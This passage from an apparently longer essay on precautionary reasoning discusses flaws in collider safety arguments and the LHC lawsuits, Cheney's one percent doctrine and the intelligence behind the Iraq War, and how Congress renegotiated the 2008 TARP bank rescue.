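Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take this into account. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Readers want the probability of disaster whether or not the argument is sound, which has two parts:

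total risk = (risk if sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

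When a report estimates a risk at almost zero, an error in the report could mean that the true risk is much higher, or at most slightly lower.

An obvious objection is that the last two numbers are invented, though there is some evidence for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Physics may be more reliable, but physicists also make mistakes. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients.

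The risk of disaster if the argument is flawed has no such evidence behind it, and the total depends heavily on it. With the other two numbers unchanged:

| Risk of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

The objection is therefore right that nobody should quote the total as a measured risk. But it doesn't justify the original figure, because a reader who accepts one in a billion as the risk is also assuming a very low value for the last term. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. When people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough and disputed probabilities.

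A flaw in a safety argument also doesn't show that a disaster is likely. When RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous the universe is. They corrected for this and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Similarly, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that developments in string theory undermined the physicist Frank Wilczek's argument that existing accelerators could not make black holes. Physicists still had other reasons to think the LHC was safe.

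Those other grounds are the best answer to the formula. For a black hole to destroy the Earth, Hawking's theory would have to fail, the black hole would have to lose its charge, and the reasoning about dense stars would have to be wrong. If each safeguard independently had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. They aren't fully independent, since one mistake about basic physics could affect several of them, but together they are much stronger than any one alone.

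Ord and colleagues praise this layered structure but think CERN's review should not be final. They calculate that even if the chance of a flaw in the review were only one in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They think nobody should assume so low a figure without an argument. This is a good reason for more checking but a weak reason for a ban, because they offer no grounds for a higher figure either. Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year also looks unworkable under the same formula. With a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the risk given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion, which no review could establish.

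A critic could turn the formula into a version of Pascal's mugging by claiming, of any activity, that the argument for its safety might be flawed. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody has described a way for this to destroy the world, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Colliders are different because someone has proposed a way they could destroy the world, even if it is very unlikely.

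### The reviewers and the lawsuits

The people who judged the colliders safe were mostly physicists with a stake in the research. Wit Busza, who co-wrote the RHIC review with three others, led an experiment at the machine. CERN's management commissioned the 2008 review of the LHC, and four of the five physicists who wrote it worked in CERN's theory division. One of them was Mangano, whose study with Giddings supplied much of the section on black holes. Kent, who wanted experts with no stake in the experiments to take part, also thanked CERN for financial support. A disaster would have killed the reviewers too, so deliberate deception is unlikely, though they could still have been prone to wishful thinking. They published their calculations so others could check them.

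In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported that the judge dismissed the case that September, ruling that American courts had no jurisdiction over the machine. Wagner appealed. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a brief for physicists including two Nobel laureates, argued that the United States could not halt the project by withdrawing its funding, which was only 10% of the total. In August 2010 the appeals court found that Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and that the US government did not control the LHC, according to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010).

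Opponents also failed in European courts. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights refused to order an emergency halt to the experiments. In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint, holding that a complainant must show a conceivable link between the experiments and the alleged harm, even when that harm is the destruction of the Earth. This requirement resembles the rule against relying on purely hypothetical risks in the Pfizer judgment.

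The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, points out that CERN has immunity from legal process in France and Switzerland, and he expected no lawsuit to reach the scientific merits. Judges would have struggled if one had, because courts deciding whether to temporarily halt an activity normally compare the harm from acting with the harm from waiting, and Johnson thinks this method breaks down when one side alleges the end of the world.

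Opponents had no recourse in the courts, so only the governments that ran CERN could have restricted the LHC, and CERN had told them there was no danger. A ban would have idled a machine that cost about $8 billion. A wider review with experts from outside physics, which Ord and colleagues had requested, would have cost far less. CERN could have held it without delaying any experiments, because an electrical fault shut the LHC down for more than a year from September 2008.

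### What safe operation shows

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and the LHC started its main physics programme in 2010 at half its design energy. CERN later raised the energy close to the design level, mainly because engineers had become confident in the magnets. The LHC's detectors have recorded the effects of more than ten quadrillion proton collisions. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 and have found no strangelets or microscopic black holes.

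Some of these results test the safety argument. Ellis and colleagues compared making a strangelet in either collider to producing an ice cube in a furnace, because the collisions are so hot. They predicted that strangelets would be even less likely to form at the LHC than at RHIC, because the quarks from the original nuclei would be spread more thinly, leaving less material to form one. They said early measurements of the particles produced would test this explanation, and the measurements broadly agreed with it.

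The Earth's survival adds much less because, as with GM crops, a run of years without disaster is weak evidence of safety when the yearly risk is small. A disaster might also be slow. In one case Giddings and Mangano examined, with two extra dimensions, a stable black hole could take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth. The evidence against that case still comes from old white dwarfs, not the LHC's safety record.

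A more powerful collider would need a new safety calculation. The most energetic cosmic rays produce collisions about 30 times as energetic as those the LHC was designed to produce, but they are much rarer, so the survival of stars provides less evidence that such collisions are safe.

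## The Iraq War and the one percent doctrine

Governments can also use precaution as a reason for war. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and several allies invaded Iraq. Their leaders said that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's dictator, had chemical and biological weapons, was trying to build nuclear ones, and might use them against the West or pass them to terrorists. Iraq had used poison gas against Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, but it had never attacked the United States with such weapons or, as far as anyone knew, given them to terrorists.

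The best-known statement of the reasoning comes from the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, two months after al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met the group's leader, Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind thinks this became a general guide to policy. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) reports that senior officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since early 2001, so the doctrine can't fully explain the invasion of Iraq.

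### What the doctrine leaves out

Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and a war that was sure to prevent it would kill 5,000. If the chance of the attack is 1%, the expected loss from doing nothing is 1,000 lives, so the war does more harm than good. It becomes worthwhile only when the chance is above 5%. Someone who treats the 1% chance as a certainty would compare 100,000 deaths with 5,000 and choose war.

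The war may also provoke an attack. If it had a 2% chance of provoking one of the same size, its expected death toll would rise to 7,000. An official who treated that 2% as a certainty too would count 105,000 deaths with the war and 100,000 without it, and would decide against war. The doctrine favours war here only if officials apply it to the enemy and not to their own plan, whereas maximin would at least require them to consider the worst outcome of every option.

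Unlikely threats are also numerous. A government that ignored 100 threats like this one should expect one attack and 100,000 deaths, whereas fighting 100 wars to prevent such attacks would kill 500,000 people.

A 1% chance of catastrophe can justify a response that does little harm. Cheney was talking about Pakistani scientists when he stated the one percent doctrine. If questioning a few of them did as much harm as losing ten lives, a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths would be far more than enough reason to do it. The doctrine becomes a problem when officials apply it to an invasion, which does far more harm. It also makes most evidence irrelevant, since the response stays the same if investigators lower the estimated chance from 20% to 2%.

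The political scientist Robert Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, finds some of this thinking in both governments. Neither expected Saddam to arm terrorists in the near future. But after September 11, leaders were less willing to accept a small chance of an enormous loss, and they worried about what might happen years later. Jervis thinks they misled the public more about how soon the danger might arrive than about the danger they saw.

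### How the uncertainty disappeared

On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, told CNN that there would always be some uncertainty about how quickly Saddam Hussein could acquire nuclear weapons, but "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." Bush used the same image in a speech a month later. Rice was openly arguing for acting without proof, though other statements left out the uncertainty.

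The intelligence agencies gave their joint view in a classified National Intelligence Estimate on 1 October. Its summary, *Key Judgments* (2002), includes dissents from the Energy Department, the Air Force and the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR). The table compares some public claims, most collected by Kaufmann, with what the agencies were telling the government in secret.

| Subject | In public | In secret |
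|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy | Rice said they were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs" | Most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department thought they probably weren't, and INR considered artillery rockets far more likely |
| Date of an Iraqi nuclear weapon | Cheney said many were convinced it would come "fairly soon" | Probably 2007 to 2009, or within a year if Iraq obtained the material abroad. INR would not give a date |
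| Chemical weapons | Bush said Iraq possessed them | The agencies agreed but had "little specific information" on the stockpile. A Defense Intelligence Agency report found "no reliable information" that Iraq was making or storing any |
| African uranium | Bush said the British had learned that Iraq sought it | INR called the claims "highly dubious" |
| Arming terrorists | Bush said terrorists with Iraqi weapons could kill hundreds of thousands | The agencies had low confidence in any judgment about whether Saddam would share weapons with al-Qaeda, even in desperation |

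The agencies also thought Iraq was holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of giving Washington a stronger reason for war. They expected Iraq to attempt such attacks if Saddam believed that an invasion threatening his survival was imminent or unavoidable. This assessment implied that preparing to invade was one of the most likely ways to provoke the attack the government feared.

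On 4 October the CIA published a shorter version of the estimate as *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version dropped "We judge that". It said that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but didn't identify those specialists as the government's own centrifuge experts. Kaufmann counts forty caveats or dissents that the administration kept secret before Congress voted. Officials then made stronger claims than either text, as when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said of the weapons in March 2003, "we know where they are".

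*Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War* (Robin, 2013) argues that what Bush and his allies did was subtler and more disturbing than simple lying, because it was well within the normal limits of national-security argument on both left and right. *War in Iraq* (Freedman, 2004) describes a long tradition of leaders overstating their case when preparing the public for sacrifice. The classified estimate was also badly wrong. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, so even a member of Congress who read every page would have believed that it did.

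### What Congress agreed to

The White House sent Congress a draft resolution on 19 September 2002. The final version let the president use the armed forces "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate" against the threat from Iraq and to enforce UN resolutions. He had to tell Congress that, in his judgment, diplomacy alone would not work. The resolution had no expiry date and didn't say what inspection results would end that authority.

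The House approved the resolution authorizing force against Iraq by 296 votes to 133 on 10 October 2002, and the Senate approved it by 77 to 23 the next day, less than four weeks before the midterm elections. The public would pay for a war, and in return the president promised to remove a danger.

Legislators had little time to examine the evidence. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, the agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction until senators asked for one that September. They finished it nine days before the House voted. Members could read the full text under guard, but the *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the summary. According to *Politics, Intelligence,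 and Academic Analysis*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Bush and Rice hadn't read all of it either.

Congress authorised the Iraq war in a rushed vote, on secret evidence and with no expiry date, all signs of a bad bargain. Supporters could answer that Iraq would never have let inspectors return without a believable threat of force, and it did let them return in November 2002. But Congress authorised both the threat and the war in one vote, and left the president to decide whether the threat had worked. It did not repeal the resolution until December 2025, and by then presidents had cited it to justify fighting the Islamic State group and killing an Iranian general.

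### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors worked in Iraq from late November 2002 until just before the invasion. By 7 March 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had visited 141 sites and found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. They judged it highly unlikely that the aluminium tubes could be used in centrifuges, and found that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were fake. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, reported that his teams had found none, that Iraq was now cooperating actively, and that completing disarmament would take months.

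The nuclear finding deserved particular weight because, as Kaufmann points out, uranium enrichment needs large, fixed plants, while a country can make chemical or biological weapons in small or mobile ones. Jervis objects that further inspections could never have proved that Saddam had disarmed, and that commanders wanted to attack before the hot weather. Those are real drawbacks of waiting, but inspections had already undermined the mushroom-cloud argument, and both governments would probably have learned a good deal about the rest of the case for war in a few more months.

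After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. David Kay, its first head, said in January 2004 that he didn't think the stockpiles had existed. His successor, Charles Duelfer, reported that September that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, though Saddam hoped to start again once sanctions ended. Troops found thousands of chemical shells and warheads over the following years, but Iraq had made them before 1991 and many had corroded.

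Official inquiries by the Senate committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 criticised the analysts and found no evidence that political pressure had changed their conclusions. Neither examined how politicians had used the intelligence, but the Senate committee did so in 2008. It found that claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda lacked support, while claims about weapons generally matched the intelligence estimates but hid the disagreements behind them. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the invasion had not been a last resort. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Policy Roundtable 1-1 (2016) on the Chilcot Inquiry* (2016), its report revealed so little new information that most observers thought it confirmed what they already believed.

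### What the war cost

About 4,500 American and 179 British service members died. Estimates of Iraqi deaths vary widely. A survey by Iraq's government and the World Health Organization estimated 151,000 violent deaths by June 2006, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. A survey in *The Lancet* covering almost the same period estimated 655,000 deaths above the normal rate, with a range of 393,000 to 943,000, though many researchers have criticised its methods. The Iraq Body Count project, which relies mainly on published reports, has recorded roughly 190,000 to 210,000 civilian deaths from violence since 2003, including those in the later war against the Islamic State.

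Before the invasion, the White House budget director suggested the war would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. The Congressional Research Service later put war spending up to 2014 at about $815 billion. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates the combined cost of the wars in Iraq and Syria at nearly $2.9 trillion, including care for veterans until 2050. Kaufmann notes that officials' promises of a short, cheap occupation went almost unchallenged in public debate.

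If the chance of an attack was 1%, the war could be expected to save as many lives as it took only if the attack would have killed 100 times as many people as the war did. Counting only American deaths, the attack would have had to kill about 450,000 people, which is within the "hundreds of thousands" Bush spoke of. Counting the 151,000 Iraqi deaths in the lower of the two surveys, it would have had to kill about 15 million. Someone who defends the invasion based on a 1% chance therefore has to give Iraqi lives very little weight and ignore the war's financial cost.

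### Why the debate didn't correct the claims

Kaufmann gives five reasons why free debate failed to weed out bad arguments for the Iraq War in 2002. People often expect it to, because voters would have to pay for a war and so have a reason to check the arguments for it.

Kaufmann puts most weight on how officials changed the question under debate. Before 2002 the main question was whether the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. Officials shifted the debate to whether anything would deter Saddam from attacking Americans. Many people who trusted containment had no settled view on this, and some came to support war. He compares this to the 1850s, when the new Republican Party moved American politics away from economic policy, where its side usually lost, and towards slavery, which split its opponents.

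The administration also decided which intelligence to release, and its claims carried the authority of the presidency, which outside critics lacked. Kaufmann adds that Democrats were divided, reporters mostly repeated official claims, and September 11 had left people frightened. None of the more than 30 senators and 100 representatives who attended hearings that summer and autumn questioned the claims about Saddam's intentions or nuclear weapons. Kaufmann cites a media watchdog's finding that only 4% of 393 people quoted on television news about Iraq in early 2003 were American sceptics.

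Between 70% and 90% of Americans came to believe that Saddam would eventually attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction. But support for an invasion rose only from about 50% in August 2002 to 66% in March 2003, so the campaign built on substantial existing support. In *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), the political scientist Jane Cramer rejects presidential power and public fear as the main explanations and gives more weight to a kind of patriotism that made opposing the president over a war look disloyal.

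### Did the analysts make an honest mistake?

Kaufmann blames the errors on officials, who he says picked the assessments that suited a policy they had already chosen, rather than on the intelligence agencies. Jervis began with a similar suspicion but changed his mind. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argues that analysts sincerely believed that Iraq had the weapons. He notes that White House pressure was heaviest over al-Qaeda, yet the agencies refused to confirm an alliance between it and Saddam. Some of the sharpest dissents on weapons came from the State Department and the Air Force, even though State and Defense were the departments most involved in making policy. The mistaken analysis of the aluminum tubes also began in the spring of 2001, before the pressure did.

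On his account, the analysts made ordinary errors of reasoning. They had underestimated Iraq's programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to repeat the mistake. They relied on very few human sources, including an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who invented his story about mobile germ laboratories. They also knew that Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so when searches found nothing, they concluded that Iraq had hidden its weapons well. No search result could have changed their minds, because they never asked what they would expect to see if the weapons were gone. In its chapter on Iraq, the presidential commission remarks that the estimate's title, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, revealed its conclusion.

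Jervis thinks the evidence would have been good enough to win a civil case against Saddam but not a criminal one. Better analysts might have reported that Iraq probably had weapons of mass destruction, without claiming to know it.

The journalist Thomas Powers disputed this in an exchange of letters with Jervis in The New York Review of Books (2010). Jervis had written that even countries opposed to the war shared the American view, but Powers replied that they didn't, and that German officials had warned the CIA about Curveball. He thinks an error so large and so useful to the White House needs a less innocent explanation. Fulton Armstrong, who served on the council that produced the estimate, also doubted that the errors were innocent, according to Commonweal (2010). Jervis concedes that analysts stopped looking hard late in 2002, once they saw that war was coming, which would explain why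 they didn't revise the estimate when inspectors found nothing.

Jervis is more convincing about chemical and biological weapons, where the mistaken belief was old and widely shared, than about al-Qaeda and the nuclear claims after February 2003. Kaufmann explains those better, since officials repeated things that their own agencies or the inspectors had rejected. The two also partly explain different events. Jervis explains why the intelligence estimate was wrong, but he doubts that a better one would have stopped Bush from going to war. According to a review in Passport's *A Roundtable on Melvyn P. Leffler, Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2024), the historian Melvyn Leffler holds a related view, that assumptions and fears drove Bush more than verifiable intelligence did.

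### Saddam's double game

Saddam also helped to create the mistake. Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping records that would satisfy inspectors, then obstructed the inspectors for years. Duelfer concluded that Saddam wanted the UN to believe he had disarmed, so that it would lift sanctions, while leaving Iran unsure. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had feared Iran more than the United States. A vague threat meant for one audience can reach another, as the one Saddam meant for Iran reached the United States.

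This argument is a better excuse for believing in 2002 that Iraq had weapons than for deciding to invade in 2003, because by March Iraq was cooperating and the ambiguity was shrinking. The United States had also given Saddam little reason to be open. Jervis points out that a threat of force works only if the target believes complying will save him, and neither government tried to assure Saddam that he would survive if he disarmed.

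It was also unclear what would have counted as proof. In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), Jervis quotes Iran's president on similar suspicions about his own country: "How can you prove that you are not a bad person?" Iraq faced the same difficulty as a company that must prove its product harmless.

### Which lessons apply to technology

The one percent doctrine is a mistake in any setting because it ignores the drawbacks and risks of the response. Someone who wants to ban a technology over a 1% chance of catastrophe must still show that the ban would do less than 1% as much harm as the catastrophe it would prevent, or give another reason for accepting the ban. A temporary pause on research often passes that test easily, but a permanent ban on something that could save many lives may not.

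The Iraq War is a poor argument against waiting, because the invasion was irreversible and continuing the inspections was the cautious option. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about unspoiled land, that delaying an irreversible step has value when more information is coming, counted against invading while the inspectors were still gathering information. The same reasoning supports holding back from building a mirror bacterium. The war doesn't show that governments should ignore frightening warnings, because it was the opponents of the invasion who were asking for more time.

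Evidence is also harder to interpret when an enemy may be hiding it. Saddam could conceal things and change his conduct when threatened, so a search that found nothing could mean either that he had no weapons or that he had hidden them. Researchers studying a mouse's immune system don't face an opponent trying to mislead them, and laboratories can usually publish and repeat the experiment. A government faces the same problem as the Iraq analysts when it has to check whether another country is secretly breaking a ban. Inspectors could then find nothing year after year, and officials who had never said what would reassure them could keep treating each empty laboratory as proof that the work was better hidden elsewhere.

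## The 2008 bank rescue

In September 2008, six years after asking Congress to authorise war in Iraq, the Bush administration asked it for $700 billion to rescue the financial system, and again wanted an answer within days. This time some of the harm was already happening in public, so legislators did not have to rely only on secret intelligence.

### What froze

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on Monday 15 September. Its failure caused heavy losses at the Reserve Fund, a money market fund, which many savers considered as safe as a bank account. Investors in similar funds became alarmed. Swagel (2009), an economist who was a senior Treasury official during the crisis, reports that they withdrew about $200 billion between 5 and 19 September, more than 7% of the funds' assets.

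Money market funds were major buyers of commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies issue to cover wages and other bills. As the funds hoarded cash, the overnight interest rate on one common type of paper rose from 2.4% to 5.7% in three trading days. Sales of paper lasting 80 days or more fell from $13.7 billion on 12 September to $2.4 billion a week later. Some companies told the Treasury they couldn't borrow at all. Swagel finds this claim hard to assess, since economists expect a sound company to find a lender at some interest rate. He suggests that other lenders needed time to take the money market funds' place.

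Officials also explained how the crisis could spread. Banks held mortgage securities that almost nobody would buy. Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, told senators on 23 September that accounting rules made banks value these securities close to a "fire-sale price". That reduced the banks' capital and forced them to sell more, which pushed the price down again. He said that if Congress did nothing, unemployment and foreclosures would rise and the economy would shrink.

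The danger was therefore credible, though nobody could say how large it was. In February, Treasury economists had predicted that unemployment would reach 6.5% or more by the end of the year if the financial trouble got worse than expected. It reached 7.2% in December and kept rising.

### What officials said in private

Bernanke and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson first warned congressional leaders on the evening of 18 September, in House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office. Accounts differ about how soon the two men expected disaster. The next morning, Senator Christopher Dodd said on television that they had described the system as "literally maybe days away from a complete meltdown", according to Common Dreams (2008). At a Senate Banking Committee hearing five days after the meeting, Senator Charles Schumer recalled Bernanke comparing the economy to a patient who would have a heart attack,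 "maybe next week, maybe in 6 months" (*Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets*, 2010).

In the most dramatic version, Pelosi (2012) said Bernanke had told those at the meeting that there would be no economy "by Monday" unless they acted immediately. Her statement the day after the meeting, *Pelosi on Financial Crisis* (2008), described a "productive meeting" about avoiding "further market disruptions". Schumer's account deserves more weight than Pelosi's 2012 account because he gave it publicly within days, with Bernanke in the room.

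In March and April 2008, Swagel and a colleague at the Treasury wrote a memo that proposed a $500 billion fund and listed ways to use it, including buying bad assets and stakes in banks. Officials didn't ask Congress for the money then because they thought it would refuse until they could say that the financial system was close to collapse. Senator Jon Tester asked in the hearing why Congress had only a week. The Treasury's delay was part of the reason. Publishing a plan for a banking collapse might have started one, but the Treasury could have discussed the options confidentially with a few committee leaders.

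### The three-page proposal

On Saturday 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft law. It would have let Paulson buy mortgage-related assets for two years, on terms he chose, from any financial institution headquartered in the United States. The limit was $700 billion "outstanding at any one time", as the Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability* points out, so he could have sold some assets and bought more. That limit equalled about 5% of the country's annual output, or roughly $2,300 per person. Paulson would have had to report to Congress, but no court or government agency could have reviewed his decisions.

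Dodd said the plan endangered the Constitution as well as the economy. Paulson replied that he had left oversight out because designing it was Congress's job. Swagel likewise calls the draft a starting point, though he admits its brevity was a mistake. This explains why the draft created no oversight bodies, but not why it barred court review, since Paulson could have left that question to Congress by not mentioning it. A rival draft by Representative Barney Frank also excluded court review, according to the ABA Journal's *Bush Bailout Plan Would Protect Treasury Secretary from Lawsuits*.

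Bernanke had a better argument for flexibility. He said nobody yet knew the best way to buy such complicated assets. That was a good reason to let the Treasury choose its methods, but a court could still have checked whether the Treasury was obeying the law.

The Treasury explained the $700 billion figure poorly. A spokeswoman told Forbes.com that it was "not based on any particular data point" and added, "We just wanted to choose a really large number." Malcolm (2008), in *You won’t believe where that $700-billion bailout figure came from*, concluded that officials had made it up to frighten people into acting quickly. The spokeswoman's remark doesn't establish that motive. Bernanke told senators that officials wanted enough money to avoid having to ask for more, and that the sum equalled about 5% of all outstanding mortgages.

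Swagel later gave a fuller justification. US firms held about $1 trillion of mortgage loans and another $1 trillion of mortgage securities and similar products, so purchases of $700 billion should have been enough to revive trading. This reasoning makes the figure plausible but doesn't explain why the Treasury chose it over $500 billion or $900 billion.

### What Congress got by bargaining

The danger was credible but the first proposal was bad, so Congress sensibly renegotiated it. Paulson had warned against adding much to the bill. When Schumer suggested giving him $150 billion at first and reviewing the results in January, Paulson called the idea "a grave mistake" that would damage confidence in the markets.

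| | Treasury draft, 20 September | Final Act, 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Up to $700 billion at once | $250 billion at first, $100 billion more at the president's request, and $350 billion that Congress could block |
| **Oversight** | Reports to Congress, no court review | A special inspector general, a congressional panel, audits and limited court review |
| **Executive pay** | No limits | Modest limits at participating firms |
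| **Taxpayers' stake** | None required | Warrants, which are rights to buy a firm's shares later at a fixed price |

Schumer's figure would have been too small. By 27 January 2009 the Treasury had put $194.2 billion into 317 banks, in addition to its aid to the insurer AIG and the carmakers. But the first $350 billion just about lasted until January, when Congress allowed the release of the rest. Releasing the money in instalments also gave Congress some influence over how the Treasury spent it. Swagel says officials realised that, to get the second half, they would have to set aside $50 billion for preventing foreclosures.

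Paulson and Bernanke had also resisted compulsory warrants, fearing that healthy banks would stay away. Hundreds of banks joined anyway, but because the terms were mild, their participation is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to harsh ones. Some safeguards did cause problems. The Treasury found it hard to compare banks' offers of mortgage securities because each seller also had to hand over warrants on its own stock.

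Congressional leaders and the administration reached a tentative deal on Sunday 28 September. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher described it to clients in *U.S. Bailout Plan Update* (2008). The House rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell almost 9%. The Senate then passed an amended version, which the House accepted and President Bush signed on 3 October.

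The bill that the House rejected already contained most of the safeguards in the table. The main changes after the vote were a temporary increase in the limit on insured bank deposits, from $100,000 to $250,000, and a large package of tax breaks, including one for makers of children's wooden arrows. On 23 September Schumer had promised not to load the bill with "extraneous amendments". The tax breaks are an example of an unrelated provision passing with an urgent measure, and this time Congress added them.

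### From buying mortgages to buying shares

The Treasury soon abandoned the plan it had presented to Congress. Many economists had argued from the start that it should put capital directly into banks. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and debts of $95 billion, so it can lose $5 billion before it becomes insolvent. If the Treasury buys $5 billion of its mortgages for what they are worth, the bank swaps one asset for another and can still lose only $5 billion. If the Treasury buys $5 billion of new shares, the bank can lose $10 billion.

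Swagel replied that the plan to buy mortgages would itself raise their price, so the Treasury could pay a fair price and still leave banks stronger. But putting capital into banks gave more protection for each dollar. On 23 September Paulson had told senators that "putting capital in institutions is about failure". On 13 October he and Bernanke met the heads of the nine largest US banks, who agreed to accept capital from the government. The Treasury set aside $250 billion for such investments, and on 12 November Paulson announced that he would not buy mortgage assets.

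Critics suspected a deliberate switch. Swagel denies it, and the Treasury did have its auctions almost ready by late October. He also says that House Republicans would never have voted for a plan that opponents could call nationalising the banks. If he is right, Congress would have rejected the rescue that replaced the one it approved.

However, the change was legal only because Congress had granted broad powers. The Act let the secretary buy "any other financial instrument" if he consulted the Fed chairman, judged the purchase necessary for financial stability and notified Congress in writing. If the legislators who wanted a detailed plan in September had got one, it might have locked the Treasury into the weaker approach.

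### What the rescue cost

The Treasury paid out $444 billion of the $700 billion, and the last investment ended in September 2023. The non-partisan Congressional Budget Office (2024), which Swagel now directs, put the final net cost at $31 billion.

| Programme | Paid out | Net cost or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for banks generally | $205 billion | $16 billion gain |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | $40 billion | $8 billion gain |
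| AIG | $68 billion | $15 billion cost |
| Carmakers | $80 billion | $12 billion cost |
| Help for mortgage borrowers | $31 billion | $31 billion cost |

Smaller programmes, mostly investment partnerships, made a gain of about $3 billion.

This was far less than people feared. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate peaked at $356 billion in April 2009, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*. But the rescue may still have been dangerous, even though it turned out well. The CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2018) adds that other federal programmes and the Federal Reserve helped to keep the cost down. Some of the support that made the bank investments profitable therefore doesn't appear in these accounts.

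### Did it prevent a collapse?

The best evidence that the rescue helped comes from the rates banks charged each other. In early October, banks charged almost 3.5 percentage points more than the expected overnight rate for one-month loans, a sign that they feared other banks would fail. After the announcements about capital on 13 October, the gap fell to about one point. In 2010 the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi estimated that without the government's whole response to the crisis, output that year would have been 11.5% lower and there would have been about 8.5 million fewer jobs.

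Neither result isolates the effect of the $700 billion programme. Blinder and Zandi's model also covered the stimulus and the Federal Reserve's measures, and it had to assume how a much deeper crisis would have developed. The government began guaranteeing new bank debt when it injected capital, so the guarantee may explain much of the fall in lending rates. Citigroup needed another $20 billion in November. The congressional panel that oversaw the programme noted in its final report that the country had avoided a second Great Depression, but did not give the programme full credit, according to HousingWire's *COP and Treasury spar over TARP's final verdict*. That judgement is fair, because it is much easier to show that the combined measures helped than that this one was indispensable.

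The evidence that the banks received a gift is stronger. The panel estimated in February 2009 that the Treasury had paid about $254 billion for investments worth $176 billion at the time. Warren Buffett had obtained much better terms when he invested in Goldman Sachs in September 2008. Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales estimated that the October 2008 measures raised the value of the largest banks' shares and debt by about $130 billion and cost taxpayers roughly $20 billion to $50 billion. Swagel says most of this gift came from the debt guarantees.

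He defends the generous terms by arguing that the government had no legal power to make a healthy bank accept capital, so it had to make an attractive offer. Veronesi and Zingales's figures also suggest that the measures created more value than they cost. But the terms can still be criticized as too generous even though the government later profited on its bank shares, because a private investor would have demanded a higher return for the same risk.

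### Was bargaining too dangerous?

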